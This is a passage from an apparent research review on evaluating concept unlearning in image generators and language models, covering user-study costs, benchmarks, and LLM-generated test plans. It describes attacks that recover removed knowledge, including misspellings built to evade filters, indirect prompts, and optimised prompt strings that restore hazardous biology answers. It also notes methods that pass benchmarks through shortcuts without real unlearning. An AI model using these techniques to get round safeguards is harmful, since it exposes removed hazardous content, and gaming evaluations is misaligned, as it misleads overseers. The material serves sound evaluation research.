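Preparing the material also takes time. Gandikota and colleagues ran a user study on the removal of four artists' styles and the style of one series. For each target, they wrote 40 prompts, collected 40 genuine works through an image search, and gathered 12 to 25 works by a similar artist. So they had collected between 260 and 325 works before anyone rated a picture.

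Their results also show how hard it is to define the limits of an artist's style. Participants saw five genuine works by an artist and a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth.

| Picture shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Genuine work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Imitation by the original generator | 3.21 |
| Genuine work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
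| Image after ESD had removed the style | 1.12 |

People were unsure even about genuine works, and they rated a similar artist's work only 0.7 points lower. With ESD, the rating fell far below the similar artist's. The style had clearly gone, but the ratings don't show how much of it a successful removal should take. If an image had scored 3.1, one evaluator might have seen a remnant of the artist's style and another a style that many painters share.

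Very little of this work carries over to a new target. The 300 Harry Potter prompts and the 30 sorted lists of words are useless for testing a model that should have forgotten *Star Wars*. The evaluator can reuse the instructions to raters, but needs new neighbours, probes and reference pictures, and has to decide where the new target's boundary lies.

### Counting the hours

User studies of concept erasure tend to be small. Gandikota and colleagues had 13 participants who gave about 170 answers each, or about 2,200 in total. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports on 11 people from the researchers' own institution, who each compared 50 pairs of images from before and after an erasure. Thakral and colleagues had 40 people judge 81 images each, for a total of 3,240 judgements. These covered six methods and nine target concepts, with three neighbouring concepts for each target. If the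 judgements were spread evenly, each method got about 15 per concept.

Larger studies that recruit people online more often report time and pay. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that 1,135 people rated 12 images each and took 14.1 minutes on average. Rating about 2,700 images five times each therefore took 267 hours, or about 70 seconds per rating, including the time spent on the rest of the survey.

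Raters can answer simple questions much faster. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) paid two cents for each multiple-choice answer, based on a wage of $16 an hour, which allows 4.5 seconds per answer. It collected five answers per sample and spent $13,433.55. In *GenEval* (2023), raters took one to two minutes to answer several questions about each picture. The 6,000 sets of answers cost $3,600 with fees, or 60 cents each.

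These figures make it possible to estimate the cost of a modest evaluation. The following count is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a team wants to compare six unlearning methods on 10 targets, with 10 neighbours per target and 30 images per neighbour. For every target it needs images from the original generator and from six unlearned versions, so the total is

$$10 \times 10 \times 30 \times (1 + 6) = 21{,}000 \text{ images}.$$

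| Time per image | One rating each | Five ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 29 hours | 146 hours |
| 70 seconds | 408 hours | 2,042 hours |

At five seconds an image, one rater could label every image in a working week. Five seconds is enough for a simple question, such as whether the picture shows Goofy, but judging whether Goofy looks worse than before takes longer. At 60 cents a rating, the price in *GenEval*, five ratings of every image would cost $63,000.

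All of these images test for collateral damage. To test for residual knowledge too, the team might use 300 probes per target, enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate if none succeeds. With six methods and 10 targets, that adds 18,000 images and another 25 hours of rating at the fastest pace. Writing the 3,000 prompts would take 50 hours at a minute each. If a developer changes the unlearning method, the team can reuse the prompts but has to rate all of the new model's images.

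Managing the raters also takes work, such as preparing practice trials to screen them. For *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023), a study of a different image-editing problem, researchers paid ten cents per trial and accepted only workers who had completed at least five easy practice trials without a mistake. Raters may also need to learn the concept. Thakral and colleagues showed theirs real examples first, since few people can tell a Welsh springer spaniel from its closest relatives.

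### What people notice, and what they miss

People are good at noticing failures that nobody thought to measure. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to remove the class "church", a classifier's accuracy on pictures of churches fell only from 74% to 54%. This shows that the removal was incomplete, but not which features were removed. When they looked at the pictures, they saw that ESD had sometimes removed the crosses but left the buildings.

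The Russian questions are a similar case. Lynch and colleagues had translated the completion prompts into Russian and found that the unlearned model still scored below the original. They took this as a sign that the forgetting carried over to other languages, though they noted that Llama 2 performed poorly in them. But someone who asked in Russian who Dumbledore was got an answer, so the average score over a fixed set of prompts can fall even when the model still answers an obvious question.

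People do worst at coverage. Shostack's two explicit leaks prove that knowledge remained, but not how common such leaks are. Even if his ten questions had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the leak rate would run from about 3% to 56%. He chose the questions because he expected them to elicit leaks, so the true rate for ordinary questions could be even lower.

Human ratings are also hard to repeat. In *Prompting AI Art* (2023), a study of how people judge prompts and pictures, researchers showed one image twice to check for consistency. They excluded four of the 58 participants because their two ratings differed by more than one category. Larger panels average out some of this noise, at the prices given above, but they can't correct a mistake in the probes. Shostack had asked about "the boy who survived", and someone pointed out only as he was finishing his paper that Harry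 Potter is "the boy who lived". With the correct phrase, the model began a story about a boy who lived in the cupboard, as Harry does in the first book, and Shostack could not decide whether to count it.

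## Fixed benchmarks and why their scores do not carry over to new concepts

With a fixed benchmark, one team does this preparation for many users. It chooses the targets, writes the probes and decides what each target covers, and other researchers test their methods on the same material. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models. They found that 82% tested a method with one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Almost half of the papers used one of five benchmarks.

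An unlearning method's score on a fixed benchmark is evidence of how it performs on the concepts in that benchmark. Several experiments give reasons to doubt that it would perform the same on a new concept, and some of them changed only a few words of a question.

### What the benchmarks contain

The table lists four benchmarks for language models and one for image generators, all from 2024. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the image benchmark, HUB.

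| Benchmark | Targets | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| *TOFU* | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | 4,000 questions, 20 per author |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security | Multiple-choice questions, with related MMLU subjects as the retain set |
| MUSE | The Harry Potter books, or a collection of news articles | Questions about the texts to forget and the texts to keep |
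| RWKU | 200 famous people | 13,131 questions, including gap-filling and adversarial ones |
| HUB | 10 celebrities, 10 artists' styles, 10 pieces of intellectual property such as Pikachu, 3 kinds of unsafe image | 16,000 prompts per target |

*TOFU* can give the clearest result. No model was trained on its 200 invented authors beforehand, so a developer can train one copy of a model on all of them and another on only the 190 to be kept, which makes the second copy a true retrained reference model. Users of MUSE also train a model on the texts before unlearning some of them. But the original training of a model such as Llama already included Harry Potter, so skipping the later training doesn't produce a model that was never trained on the books.

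WMDP and RWKU test knowledge that models acquired in their original training, so neither comes with a reference model trained without that knowledge. A low WMDP score means the model can no longer pick the right options in that list of questions. RWKU has several types of question about each person but few questions per person, such as 47 for Stephen King. Even if those 47 were a random sample of what people might ask about him, a model that failed them all could still have a leak rate as high as 6%.

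HUB is much larger because a language model wrote most of it. The model listed attributes of each target, then wrote about 10,000 prompts in all, each combining up to three attributes. Moon and colleagues had 1,000 of these prompts translated into each of five languages, and used an optimisation program to produce 1,000 adversarial prompts. To test for collateral damage, they took the 100 entries in WordNet, a dictionary database, that CLIP scored as closest to the target, and had the generator produce ten images of each.

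Mickey Mouse is one of HUB's targets, so a studio that wants him removed could use the benchmark as is. Most of the procedure would also work for a character outside the list, because it starts from a name. The step that checks whether an image shows the target is harder to transfer. For celebrities, HUB uses a classifier trained on particular faces. For characters and styles, it uses a vision-language model to compare a new picture with three from the original generator and decide whether it shows the same thing. This model was correct on about 83% of test images whose content was known.

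### The same method on different kinds of concept

Moon and colleagues used HUB to test seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows how often the target still appeared for three of them: ESD and Receler, which were described earlier, and UCE. UCE directly calculates new weights for the layers that read the prompt, which takes a few seconds and requires no training run.

| Targets | Original | UCE | ESD | Receler |
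|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.8% |
| Intellectual property | 68.3% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Artists' styles | 63.8% | 36.3% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe images | 64.7% | 60.3% | 34.3% | 27.2% |

A test on celebrities alone would have made UCE look nearly perfect. But it left more than half of the original rate in place for artists' styles and did almost nothing for unsafe images. The judge's errors could explain differences of a few points, but not a gap this wide. All these figures come from one generator, one set of prompts per target and one research team, so the type of concept is the most likely explanation.

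The choice of prompts affects scores even when the type of concept stays the same. Moon and colleagues compared the prompts for unsafe images in their benchmark, HUB, with I2P, the set of 4,703 risky prompts that Gandikota and colleagues had used. A method called Selective Amnesia reduced the share of unsafe images by 24% on I2P and by about half on HUB's prompts. Another method, MACE, reduced it by 19% on I2P and 47% on HUB's prompts. The original generator produced unsafe images half as often on I2P as on HUB's prompts, so the methods had fewer to remove.

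An overall ranking hides these differences. When Moon and colleagues ranked the seven methods on nine measures and averaged the ranks, UCE came first, although it was sixth at both removing the target and resisting adversarial prompts. Five of the nine measures concern image quality, agreement with the rest of the prompt and damage to other concepts, and a method can do well on these by changing the model very little. A studio with a legal duty to stop its generator from drawing a character would care mainly about removal and resistance to adversarial prompts, where UCE did badly.

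HUB also found that removing Pikachu can damage a generator's ability to draw bananas and lemons, which few people listing related concepts by hand would have thought to test. The original generator drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten attempts and a lemon in nine. After Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu, it drew two bananas and three lemons with ESD, and one of each with Receler. With MACE, the published example still looked something like a banana, but was the wrong colour. Ten images per word is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible, since Pikachu is yellow and CLIP places it near other yellow things.

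*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts* (2025) uses automatic rating to score 20,224 images per model. A person who needed five seconds per image would spend 28 hours on each model. Automatic rating makes it possible to repeat image tests of this size for every new method.

### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues tested how much scores on the text benchmarks change when the questions are slightly different. They limited themselves to coherent English questions on the benchmark's own subject, with no access to the model's weights and no automated search for weaknesses.

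In their first experiment, they joined two *TOFU* questions into one prompt. One asked for the name of an author born in Astana (Nikolai Abilov), whom the model should have forgotten. The other asked for the name of an author born in Accra (Adwoa Ampomah), whom it should have remembered. The retrained reference model behaved correctly, getting Abilov wrong and Ampomah right.

The unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. A model trained to prefer refusals, a baseline from *TOFU*, refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten subjects and garbles them before they reach the model, left this prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors. Across all the pairs, these two methods mostly refused, so their scores on the authors to be kept fell sharply, although both had done well when the same questions were asked alone. Gradient ascent scored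 lower than either on single questions, but pairing barely changed its score.

In their second experiment, Thaker and colleagues took the MMLU biology and general-knowledge questions that WMDP uses to check whether unlearning damages other knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text that the model had been trained to forget. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the virus might have become a right answer. The original model mostly did better after the change, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. With RMU, accuracy across MMLU fell by 28%, to near the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing.

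RMU scrambles the model's activations when the input resembles the forget set, and a single virus name seems to be enough to trigger this. The problem did not show up on the standard benchmark because its ordinary questions rarely contain such names, though a biology student's questions might well contain them.

Both experiments mix things to forget with things to keep, which benchmarks usually separate. *DUSK* (2025) builds this mixture into its documents and tests knowledge that appears in both the documents to forget and the documents to keep. Suppose a newspaper wants its report of an election removed, and an encyclopaedia article in the retain set names the same winner. A model retrained without the report would still know who won, so an evaluator who counts that answer as a leak would penalise correct unlearning.

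Existing benchmarks build into their scores a choice about which related knowledge a model should keep, even when the right choice is unclear. RMU lowered accuracy on MMLU's college virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. WMDP counts this as damage, but much of virology is also needed to make a biological weapon, so perfectly removing the dangerous knowledge might lower the score too. RWKU tests whether a model can forget a celebrity and keep neighbouring facts, and none of its baseline methods did both well. Thaker and colleagues suggest that the two goals may sometimes be incompatible.

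### Passing without unlearning

A developer can also pass some benchmarks without changing the model. Almost every *TOFU* question or answer contains the full name of the author it concerns. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the model's reply with an apology whenever it finds the name of a forgotten author. With 20 authors to forget, the filter blocked 99.7% of the questions about them and none of the others. It missed one question that gave only the author's surname.

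The filter would fail whenever someone described an author without naming him and the model's reply didn't name him either. It might still be useful as a safeguard for a commercial chatbot. But it scores as well as perfect unlearning would, even though the model's weights still contain everything they did before.

ECO's success on WMDP had a similar cause, which its developers had apparently not noticed. The testing software begins each question with a line naming its subject. Many of the questions the model should still be able to answer come from subjects such as "college biology", while WMDP's own subject names never contain "college", and ECO's classifier had learned to look for that word. Without the introductory line, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than chance. This was the first published version of ECO, and later versions may not share the flaw.

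Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are a limited measure of progress and can be misleading. They recommend that benchmarks include questions in formats that developers haven't seen. They would also restrict the word "unlearning" to removing the influence of specific training data, and call the removal of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". By that definition, removing Mickey Mouse from an image generator isn't unlearning, because nobody has a list of the training images it learned to draw him from. Whatever the removal is called, the studio would still need to find out whether the generator can draw him.

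### When the test supplies the answer

Thaker and colleagues mostly found scores that made unlearning look better than it was. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that can make it look worse. Some tests put new information into the model, which an evaluator may then mistake for knowledge that survived unlearning.

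Further training is the clearest case. Łucki and colleagues (2024) used RMU to lower a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, then restored it to 62.4% by training the model on five examples from the retain set. Five unrelated examples can hardly teach a model biology, so this looks like strong evidence that RMU had only hidden the knowledge, assuming that training on the retain set can't by itself improve answers about the forget set.

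Feng and colleagues tested that assumption on *TOFU*. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before *TOFU* existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose markedly, although it had never seen the facts they asked about, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Part of the rise may also have come from overlap, since there were ten questions per author and some of the remaining questions may have been about authors covered in training. Either way, a developer who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have blamed the unlearning method.

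A prompt can also carry information. In another attack by Łucki and colleagues, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens that brings the forgotten knowledge back when it stands in front of a question. The string raised accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to specify that many answers with the most that such a string can hold, given a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

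$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The string could therefore contain the answers in principle, but that doesn't show that it did. The program used fewer than ten questions to find the string, and it is hard to see how those could have supplied the answers to the other 1,290. However, the program also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which could answer the questions, so some knowledge might have entered the string that way.

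Their next experiment is more persuasive. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it and seven of the questions to find a string. Putting this string in front of the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. That model had not undergone unlearning, so the increase can't have come from recovering knowledge removed by unlearning. The string may have carried answers or only made the model better at choosing answer letters.

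Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these results. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They want evaluators to state how much a test could have added, as they did in bits. The second, downstream task awareness, is that evaluators should test a model in the ways people will use it.

The second principle is needed because results varied so much with the form of the answer. With an optimised string in front of the questions, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it wrote the answer out. In another test, Feng and colleagues took the first 100 questions on each WMDP subject and searched for a short string that would produce the right answer. When the models chose a letter, such strings worked slightly less often on the RMU and NPO models than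 on the original. When the models wrote the answer out, the strings worked less often on the RMU model than on the original, but more often on the NPO model.

The first principle also affects the recovery test by Singh and colleagues, who trained their unlearned model further on unrelated text. The experiment with Phi-1.5 suggests that even this test needs a control model that never knew the facts and gets the same further training. *TOFU* makes such a control possible.

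### Giving the model a search tool

People increasingly use language models as agents that can search the web or a database before answering. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested how access to these tools affects RWKU scores. They unlearned celebrities from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, then asked it the same questions with and without tools. The table gives ROUGE-L scores as percentages, where lower scores mean more forgetting.

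| Model | Alone | With tools | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 | 16.9 |
| After gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 15.3 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 24.0 |

After gradient ascent, the model with tools scored higher than the original did without them. Most of the rise probably came from fresh retrieval rather than failed unlearning. The original model gained slightly more from the tools than the gradient-ascent model did. Chen and colleagues had also put summaries about famous people into a database that the agent could search, so an agent that had never heard of Stephen King could have looked him up there. They didn't test such an agent, so the scores can't show how far the unlearned agents were from real ignorance.

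As a control for NPO, they ran the model in the agent software with the tools switched off. It scored 45.8, barely more than it had alone, so the tools account for 22.8 points of the 24-point increase. They report no such control for gradient ascent.

Retrieval doesn't explain every answer, though. One question was where King, whose stories explore horror and suspense, was born. Without tools, an unlearned model replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. Run as an agent, the same model searched, reported that the search had found no birthplace, and then gave the right answer, Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". That answer almost certainly came from the weights. One example can't show how common this is, but it shows why an evaluator needs the record of each search as well as the final score.

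Whether retrieval counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the request. If King had asked a company to remove his data from its model, the agent's ability to find his birthplace online would not show that the company had refused. Chen and colleagues instead consider a developer that must keep certain content out of the answers but can't control which tools its customers add. They therefore trained the model further to avoid looking for the target, and the NPO agent's score fell from 68.6 to 47.5. In one of their examples, the retrained agent names Ramsey Campbell instead of H. P. Lovecraft as the writer of a book, and claims that "external knowledge" confirms it. The benchmark counts this as successful forgetting, even though a user would consider the answer false.

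Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, got the opposite result from a similar change. They extended *TOFU* with a searchable set of web pages and a memory that supplies stored facts, and tested three unlearning methods on two models with eight billion parameters each. Search lowered the average score on forgotten authors from 29.7% to 12.9%, but it also lowered the score on authors to be kept from 34.9% to 17.3%. One of the models left up to 58% of its answers empty. In such cases, a low score on the forgotten authors reflects a broken agent more than it reflects unlearning.

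The ranking of methods changed too. On the Qwen3-8B model, a method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions had the best forgetting score without tools or memory, at 16.8%, but the worst with both, at 36.9%. The model hardly ever searched in that setting, so the memory probably caused the change. Lin and colleagues write that the memory covers all 200 authors, but they also write in a caption that it contains no record of the forgotten ones. If it did hold facts about those authors, the model was reading them back, but otherwise the rise is much harder to explain.

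### What fixed benchmarks are good for

Researchers found most of these problems because the benchmarks are fixed and public. Thaker and colleagues could change one option in each question and attribute the drop in accuracy to that change. If every team had written its own questions, a difference between two methods' scores might have come from the questions. Fixed probes also let developers compare a method's current version with last month's, which is most of what they need from day to day.

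Clean ground truth is a bigger advantage and harder to replace. The right response to the paired question about Abilov and Ampomah is known because a retrained model's answer is on record. Even the doubts about *TOFU* depend on this ground truth, since Feng and colleagues needed a model that had certainly never read about the invented authors. Nobody can produce such a model for a celebrity or a cartoon character at a reasonable cost.

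A fixed benchmark is therefore more useful for rejecting a method than for showing that it works. A developer whose method fails on 20 invented authors has little reason to expect it to do better on a real person, who is described in many more documents. If the method succeeds, the developer may have fitted it to the published questions. Even without such fitting, its success may depend on the kind of concept, as UCE's results on celebrities and painters show.

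Better questions can fix some of this. Researchers have since generated new questions around WMDP's topics and found overlap between the two halves of MUSE. These repairs improve the evidence about concepts already in the benchmarks, but they couldn't have revealed that removing Pikachu would damage a generator's images of bananas. Moon and colleagues found that only because they searched a dictionary for Pikachu's neighbours and had the generator draw them. For a character outside HUB's list, someone has to repeat that search, write new prompts and check that the judge can recognise the character.

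## Tests generated by a language model from the name of a concept

A program called autoeval-dmun uses a language model to prepare the tests. The evaluator enters the name of a target concept and gets back a plan containing ten neighbouring concepts in order of closeness, ten misspellings of the target's name, and ten prompts meant to suggest the target without naming it. The program then runs the image generator and computes the scores.

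Yeats and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory introduced the tool in July 2025. They tried it mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after unlearning with ESD or Receler at default settings. They used three of Meta's Llama models as assistant models: two text models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and a vision-language model with 90 billion.

### From a name to ten neighbours

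To measure collateral damage, the tool goes through six steps.

1. It asks the assistant model for ten concepts close to the target, and repeats the request twice, which gives up to 30 names.
2. It merges the answers and removes duplicates.
3. It shuffles the list, asks the assistant to sort it by relevance to the target, and does this three times with different shuffles.
4. It averages each concept's three positions and keeps the ten concepts with the best averages.
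5. The original and the unlearned generator each draw 30 images of every concept, or 600 images in all.
6. It computes KID between the two sets of images for each concept, then compares the order of the KID values with the order of similarity.

The repetition is there because language models are erratic. A single request may miss an obvious neighbour, and the order in which a list arrives can influence the order in which the model returns it. If the assistant puts Goofy second, fifth and second in three shuffled lists, his average position is third. The last step gives the Spearman correlation

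$$r_s = \rho\left(\{(R[s_i], R[m_i])\}_i\right),$$

where $R[s_i]$ is the average similarity rank of concept $i$ and $R[m_i]$ is the rank of its KID. As before, a negative value means that closer concepts changed more.

The assistants produced different lists for Mickey Mouse. The 8B model left out Minnie Mouse, while both larger models put her first. The 90B model also listed Oswald the Lucky Rabbit, Bosko and Krazy Kat, old cartoon characters that few evaluators would have thought of. But if the original generator never learned to draw Bosko, a change in its pictures of him isn't damage. The tool records how often CLIP recognises each concept, so an evaluator could use that rate to drop neighbours that the original generator couldn't draw, though the published procedure doesn't include this step.

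The 8B list also includes "Disney", a company, and "Looney Tunes", a series of cartoons. It is unclear what a correct picture of either would show. When CLIP uses the list as its labels, it could also reasonably label a picture of Mickey "Disney", and the evaluator would then wrongly count the picture as a success for unlearning.

### Nine correlations

Yeats and colleagues report nine correlations, for two targets.

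| Target and unlearning method | 8B assistant | 70B assistant | 90B vision assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 car, ESD | −0.126 | −0.570 | −0.672 |
| Formula 1 car, Receler | −0.356 | −0.637 | −0.636 |
| Van Gogh style, Receler | −0.664 | −0.753 | −0.717 |

They conclude that the assistants' similarity judgments correlate well with the damage, and that more capable assistants tend to give stronger correlations. All nine correlations are negative, with an average of −0.57, so their general direction agrees with the claim and with earlier work on everyday image classes, which found that erasure affects closer concepts more.

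Ten concepts are very few for a correlation, though. If similarity and damage were unrelated, a value at least as far from zero as 0.648 would still turn up 5% of the time, in one direction or the other. Only four of the nine results pass that threshold, and three of those concern Van Gogh. A reader who accepts that the researchers were looking only for a negative correlation can use a one-sided threshold of 0.564, which seven results pass. (Both thresholds assume no ties, and averaged ranks can tie.)

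The nine results also overlap. All three assistants' results for Formula 1 cars and ESD come from the same unlearned generator, and each assistant's list of cars is used for both ESD and Receler. If the nine results were independent, the chance of all of them being negative by luck would be 1 in 512. With only two independent results, one per target, it would be 1 in 4. The strength of the evidence lies between these two cases.

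The evidence for differences between assistants is weaker still. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.92 to −0.07 for the correlation of −0.672, and from −0.70 to +0.55 for the correlation of −0.126. These intervals overlap so much that even the widest gap in the table could easily be due to chance. The 8B model comes last in all three rows, which is some evidence that it was the worst assistant. The 90B model clearly beats the 70B model in one row, ties with it in another and loses in the last.

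The KID values are noisy because each set has only 30 images, and noise in one ranking usually pulls a correlation towards zero. The true relation between similarity and damage may therefore be stronger than it appears in the table. Drawing a second batch of 30 images from the original generator and computing KID between the two batches would give a rough estimate of the noise.

### Three assistants, three lists

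A larger problem is that each assistant ranked a different list. For Formula 1 cars, the 8B model mostly listed other single-seat racing cars, such as Formula 2 and Formula 3 cars. The 70B model listed three kinds of single-seater and then seven entries from endurance racing, such as "Le Mans prototype". The 90B model listed specific cars, such as the Ligier JS P217 and the Chaparral 2J. The 8B and 90B lists have no names in common.

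Differences in how widely the lists range could produce the pattern in the table even if all three models were equally good at ranking. When every concept on a list is about equally close to the target, the differences in damage are small and noise easily changes their order. A list that runs from near-copies of a Formula 1 car to cars with enclosed wheels has a wider range, so the order is easier to get right. Adding tennis players and airplanes to that list would probably strengthen the correlation further without giving the evaluator any useful information.

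The 8B list also contains both "Indycar" and "Indy car", and both "Open-wheeler" and "Open-wheel racing car", which the step that removes duplicates missed. Any difference in measured damage between "Indycar" and "Indy car" is probably noise or an effect of the spelling, but their order still affects the correlation.

A fairer comparison would merge the three lists, measure the damage to every concept once, and have each assistant rank the merged list. It should also include a method that takes less compute than the language model. For example, Moon and colleagues used CLIP to pick neighbours from a dictionary database, and Thakral and colleagues compared generated pictures. Yeats and colleagues don't report how well a ranking from such a method would have predicted the damage. Shared wording might also explain part of the effect, because three of the 8B model's neighbours contain the word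 "Formula".

The Van Gogh lists have a different fault, which is that they include his own paintings. The 8B and 90B models both named *The Starry Night* as the closest neighbour of "Van Gogh style", and the 8B model also named *The Night Café*. A generator that has unlearned his style should no longer be able to produce *The Starry Night*, so the tool would count successful removal as collateral damage.

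Including *The Starry Night* would also make the correlation look stronger if the painting was the most damaged of the ten concepts, as one would hope after a successful removal. In that case, leaving it out would weaken the 90B model's correlation from −0.717 to about −0.61 and the 8B model's from −0.664 to about −0.54. Both would then miss the two-sided significance threshold for nine concepts, which is 0.70 in magnitude. The 70B model's list contains none of Van Gogh's own paintings and gives the strongest correlation, −0.753, so the relation doesn't depend on mistakenly including one.

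Even a perfect correlation within a list wouldn't show that the list is complete. In the HUB tests, removing Pikachu damaged bananas and lemons, probably because they are yellow. None of the nine published lists contains a neighbour that shares only a colour or a shape with its target. The tool prompted the assistants for concepts with related meanings, but a generator can confuse concepts for other reasons. A milder example is Winnie the Pooh, who ranked eighth on the 8B model's list for Mickey but was one of the three characters the researchers singled out as most affected by ESD.

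### Misspellings and hints

The search for residual knowledge uses two kinds of adversarial prompt. The first misspells the concept's name, which tests whether removal depends on the spelling, as it may for ESD and Receler because both train on the name. The second is a detailed description, written by the assistant, that should evoke the target without mentioning it. For both kinds, the tool repeats the request, removes duplicates, ranks the results and keeps the best ten.

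The 8B model's misspellings look like a person's mistakes ("Mickey Mouze", "Micky Mous"). The larger models tended to replace letters with digits, as a user might when trying to get past a filter ("M1ck3y M0us3"). The 90B model's ten misspellings of "Formula 1 car" amount to only eight different prompts, because "Formul4 1 caR" appears twice and two others differ only in a capital letter, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 ignores. One of the 8B model's entries is "F1 car", an excellent test because it is the usual abbreviation.

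The descriptions are more uneven. Two of the 8B model's ten indirect prompts for a Formula 1 car begin with "A Formula One car". A program could reject prompts that name the target, but a search for the exact string "Formula 1 car" would have missed both.

All ten of its prompts for Mickey mention white gloves, and eight of them add black shoes. Even with ten independent prompts, ten clean results would leave an upper bound of 26% on the leak rate, and ten versions of the same description are weaker evidence than that. Two of the ten wrongly describe a yellow mouse. The 70B model's prompts twice mention a high-pitched voice, which a picture can't show, and three of the 90B model's prompts put Mickey in a yellow shirt.

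The target was Van Gogh's style, but seven of the 8B model's ten prompts describe only a subject, such as a wheat field at dawn or a cypress at sunset. A generator that has completely lost the style should still be able to draw a wheat field. The 70B model's prompts suited the task better, mostly describing thick brushstrokes and swirling skies.

### What the adversarial prompts brought back

Yeats and colleagues gave the adversarial prompts to a model from which ESD had removed Mickey and to one from which Receler had removed Van Gogh's style. They then used CLIP to label each picture as the target or one of the ten neighbours. For Mickey, every adversarial prompt produced more pictures labelled as the target than his name alone did, and half of the prompts raised the rate by about 30 percentage points. For Van Gogh, some prompts raised it by 60 to 80 points.

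These effects are large, and a test that used only the names would have missed them. It is harder to say how much of them is residual knowledge, because CLIP has to choose one of the labels even when none fits. If the labels come from the 8B model's list, Mickey is the only mouse among them, so CLIP would probably label a generic cartoon mouse in white gloves as Mickey. If Minnie were also on the list, CLIP might label some of those pictures as Minnie instead.

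The Van Gogh figures have the same weakness. A prompt for thick brushstrokes and a swirling night sky describes most of what people recognise in his paintings, so a generator that was never trained on them might still produce an image that CLIP classifies as Van Gogh. Part of the knowledge would then have come from the prompt, which is the problem Feng and colleagues found in tests of language models. Misspelled names such as "Vangoh" avoid this because they don't describe his style.

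Running the same prompts through the original generator would help to interpret the results. If a hint produced Mickey in 90% of the original's pictures and 30% of the unlearned model's, ESD would have substantially reduced his appearances even when the prompt didn't name him. If both rates were 30%, unlearning would have had no effect on that prompt. The published comparison with the plain name on the unlearned generator can't distinguish these cases.

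The last experiment used FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, and Ablating Concepts, a method that trains the generator to draw a substitute in place of the target. The target was "Formula 1 car" and the substitute was "car". When the prompt named a Formula 1 car, CLIP, choosing between these two labels, recognised one in every picture from the original model and in none after unlearning. With prompts from the 90B assistant, it recognised one in at most 20% of the unlearned model's pictures.

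The 20% is the result for the most successful prompt, not the average. Two of the ten prompts ask for an "open-wheel racing car", and one of these adds a flap for reducing drag, a well-known Formula 1 feature. With only two labels, CLIP would probably classify any single-seat racing car as a Formula 1 car. Whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the person who asked for the removal also wanted IndyCars removed.

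### A second version with more kinds of neighbour

The same group has since built a successor, autoeval-unlearning. Scott Mahan is the first author of its paper. *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026), the listing for a June workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, gives the title as *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*. The new tool replaces the single list of neighbours with several types of relation. The table's examples come from its plan for *Star Wars*.

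| Relation | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Other names for the target | None |
| Hypernyms | Broader categories that include the target | Space opera, film franchise |
| Siblings | Separate concepts of a similar kind | *Star Trek*, *Babylon 5* |
| Unique attributes | Parts that belong only to the target | Lightsabers, Chewbacca |
| Non-unique attributes | Parts that other things also have | Robots, spaceships |
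| Instances | Specific examples of the target | Yoda, the Millennium Falcon |
| Coincidental concepts | Things that tend to appear alongside the target | Bounty hunters, blasters |

The distinctions matter because losing the ability to draw something can be good or bad, depending on how it relates to the removed concept. After the removal of *Star Wars*, a generator should no longer be able to draw Chewbacca, but it should still be able to draw a robot. The older tool would have put both on one list. *The Starry Night* could now be listed as an instance of Van Gogh's style, so that losing it counts as a success when that style is removed.

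The assistant model lists the broader categories first and receives them as hints when it generates siblings. After listing *Star Wars* as a film franchise and a space opera, it is more likely to suggest other space operas than other things with swords. The model is also instructed to use names that are clear out of context, which explains entries such as "Yoda, a fictional character" and "Halo (video game)". Mickey's plan still lists "Pluto", which could mean the dog or the planet.

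### Five questions about the white gloves

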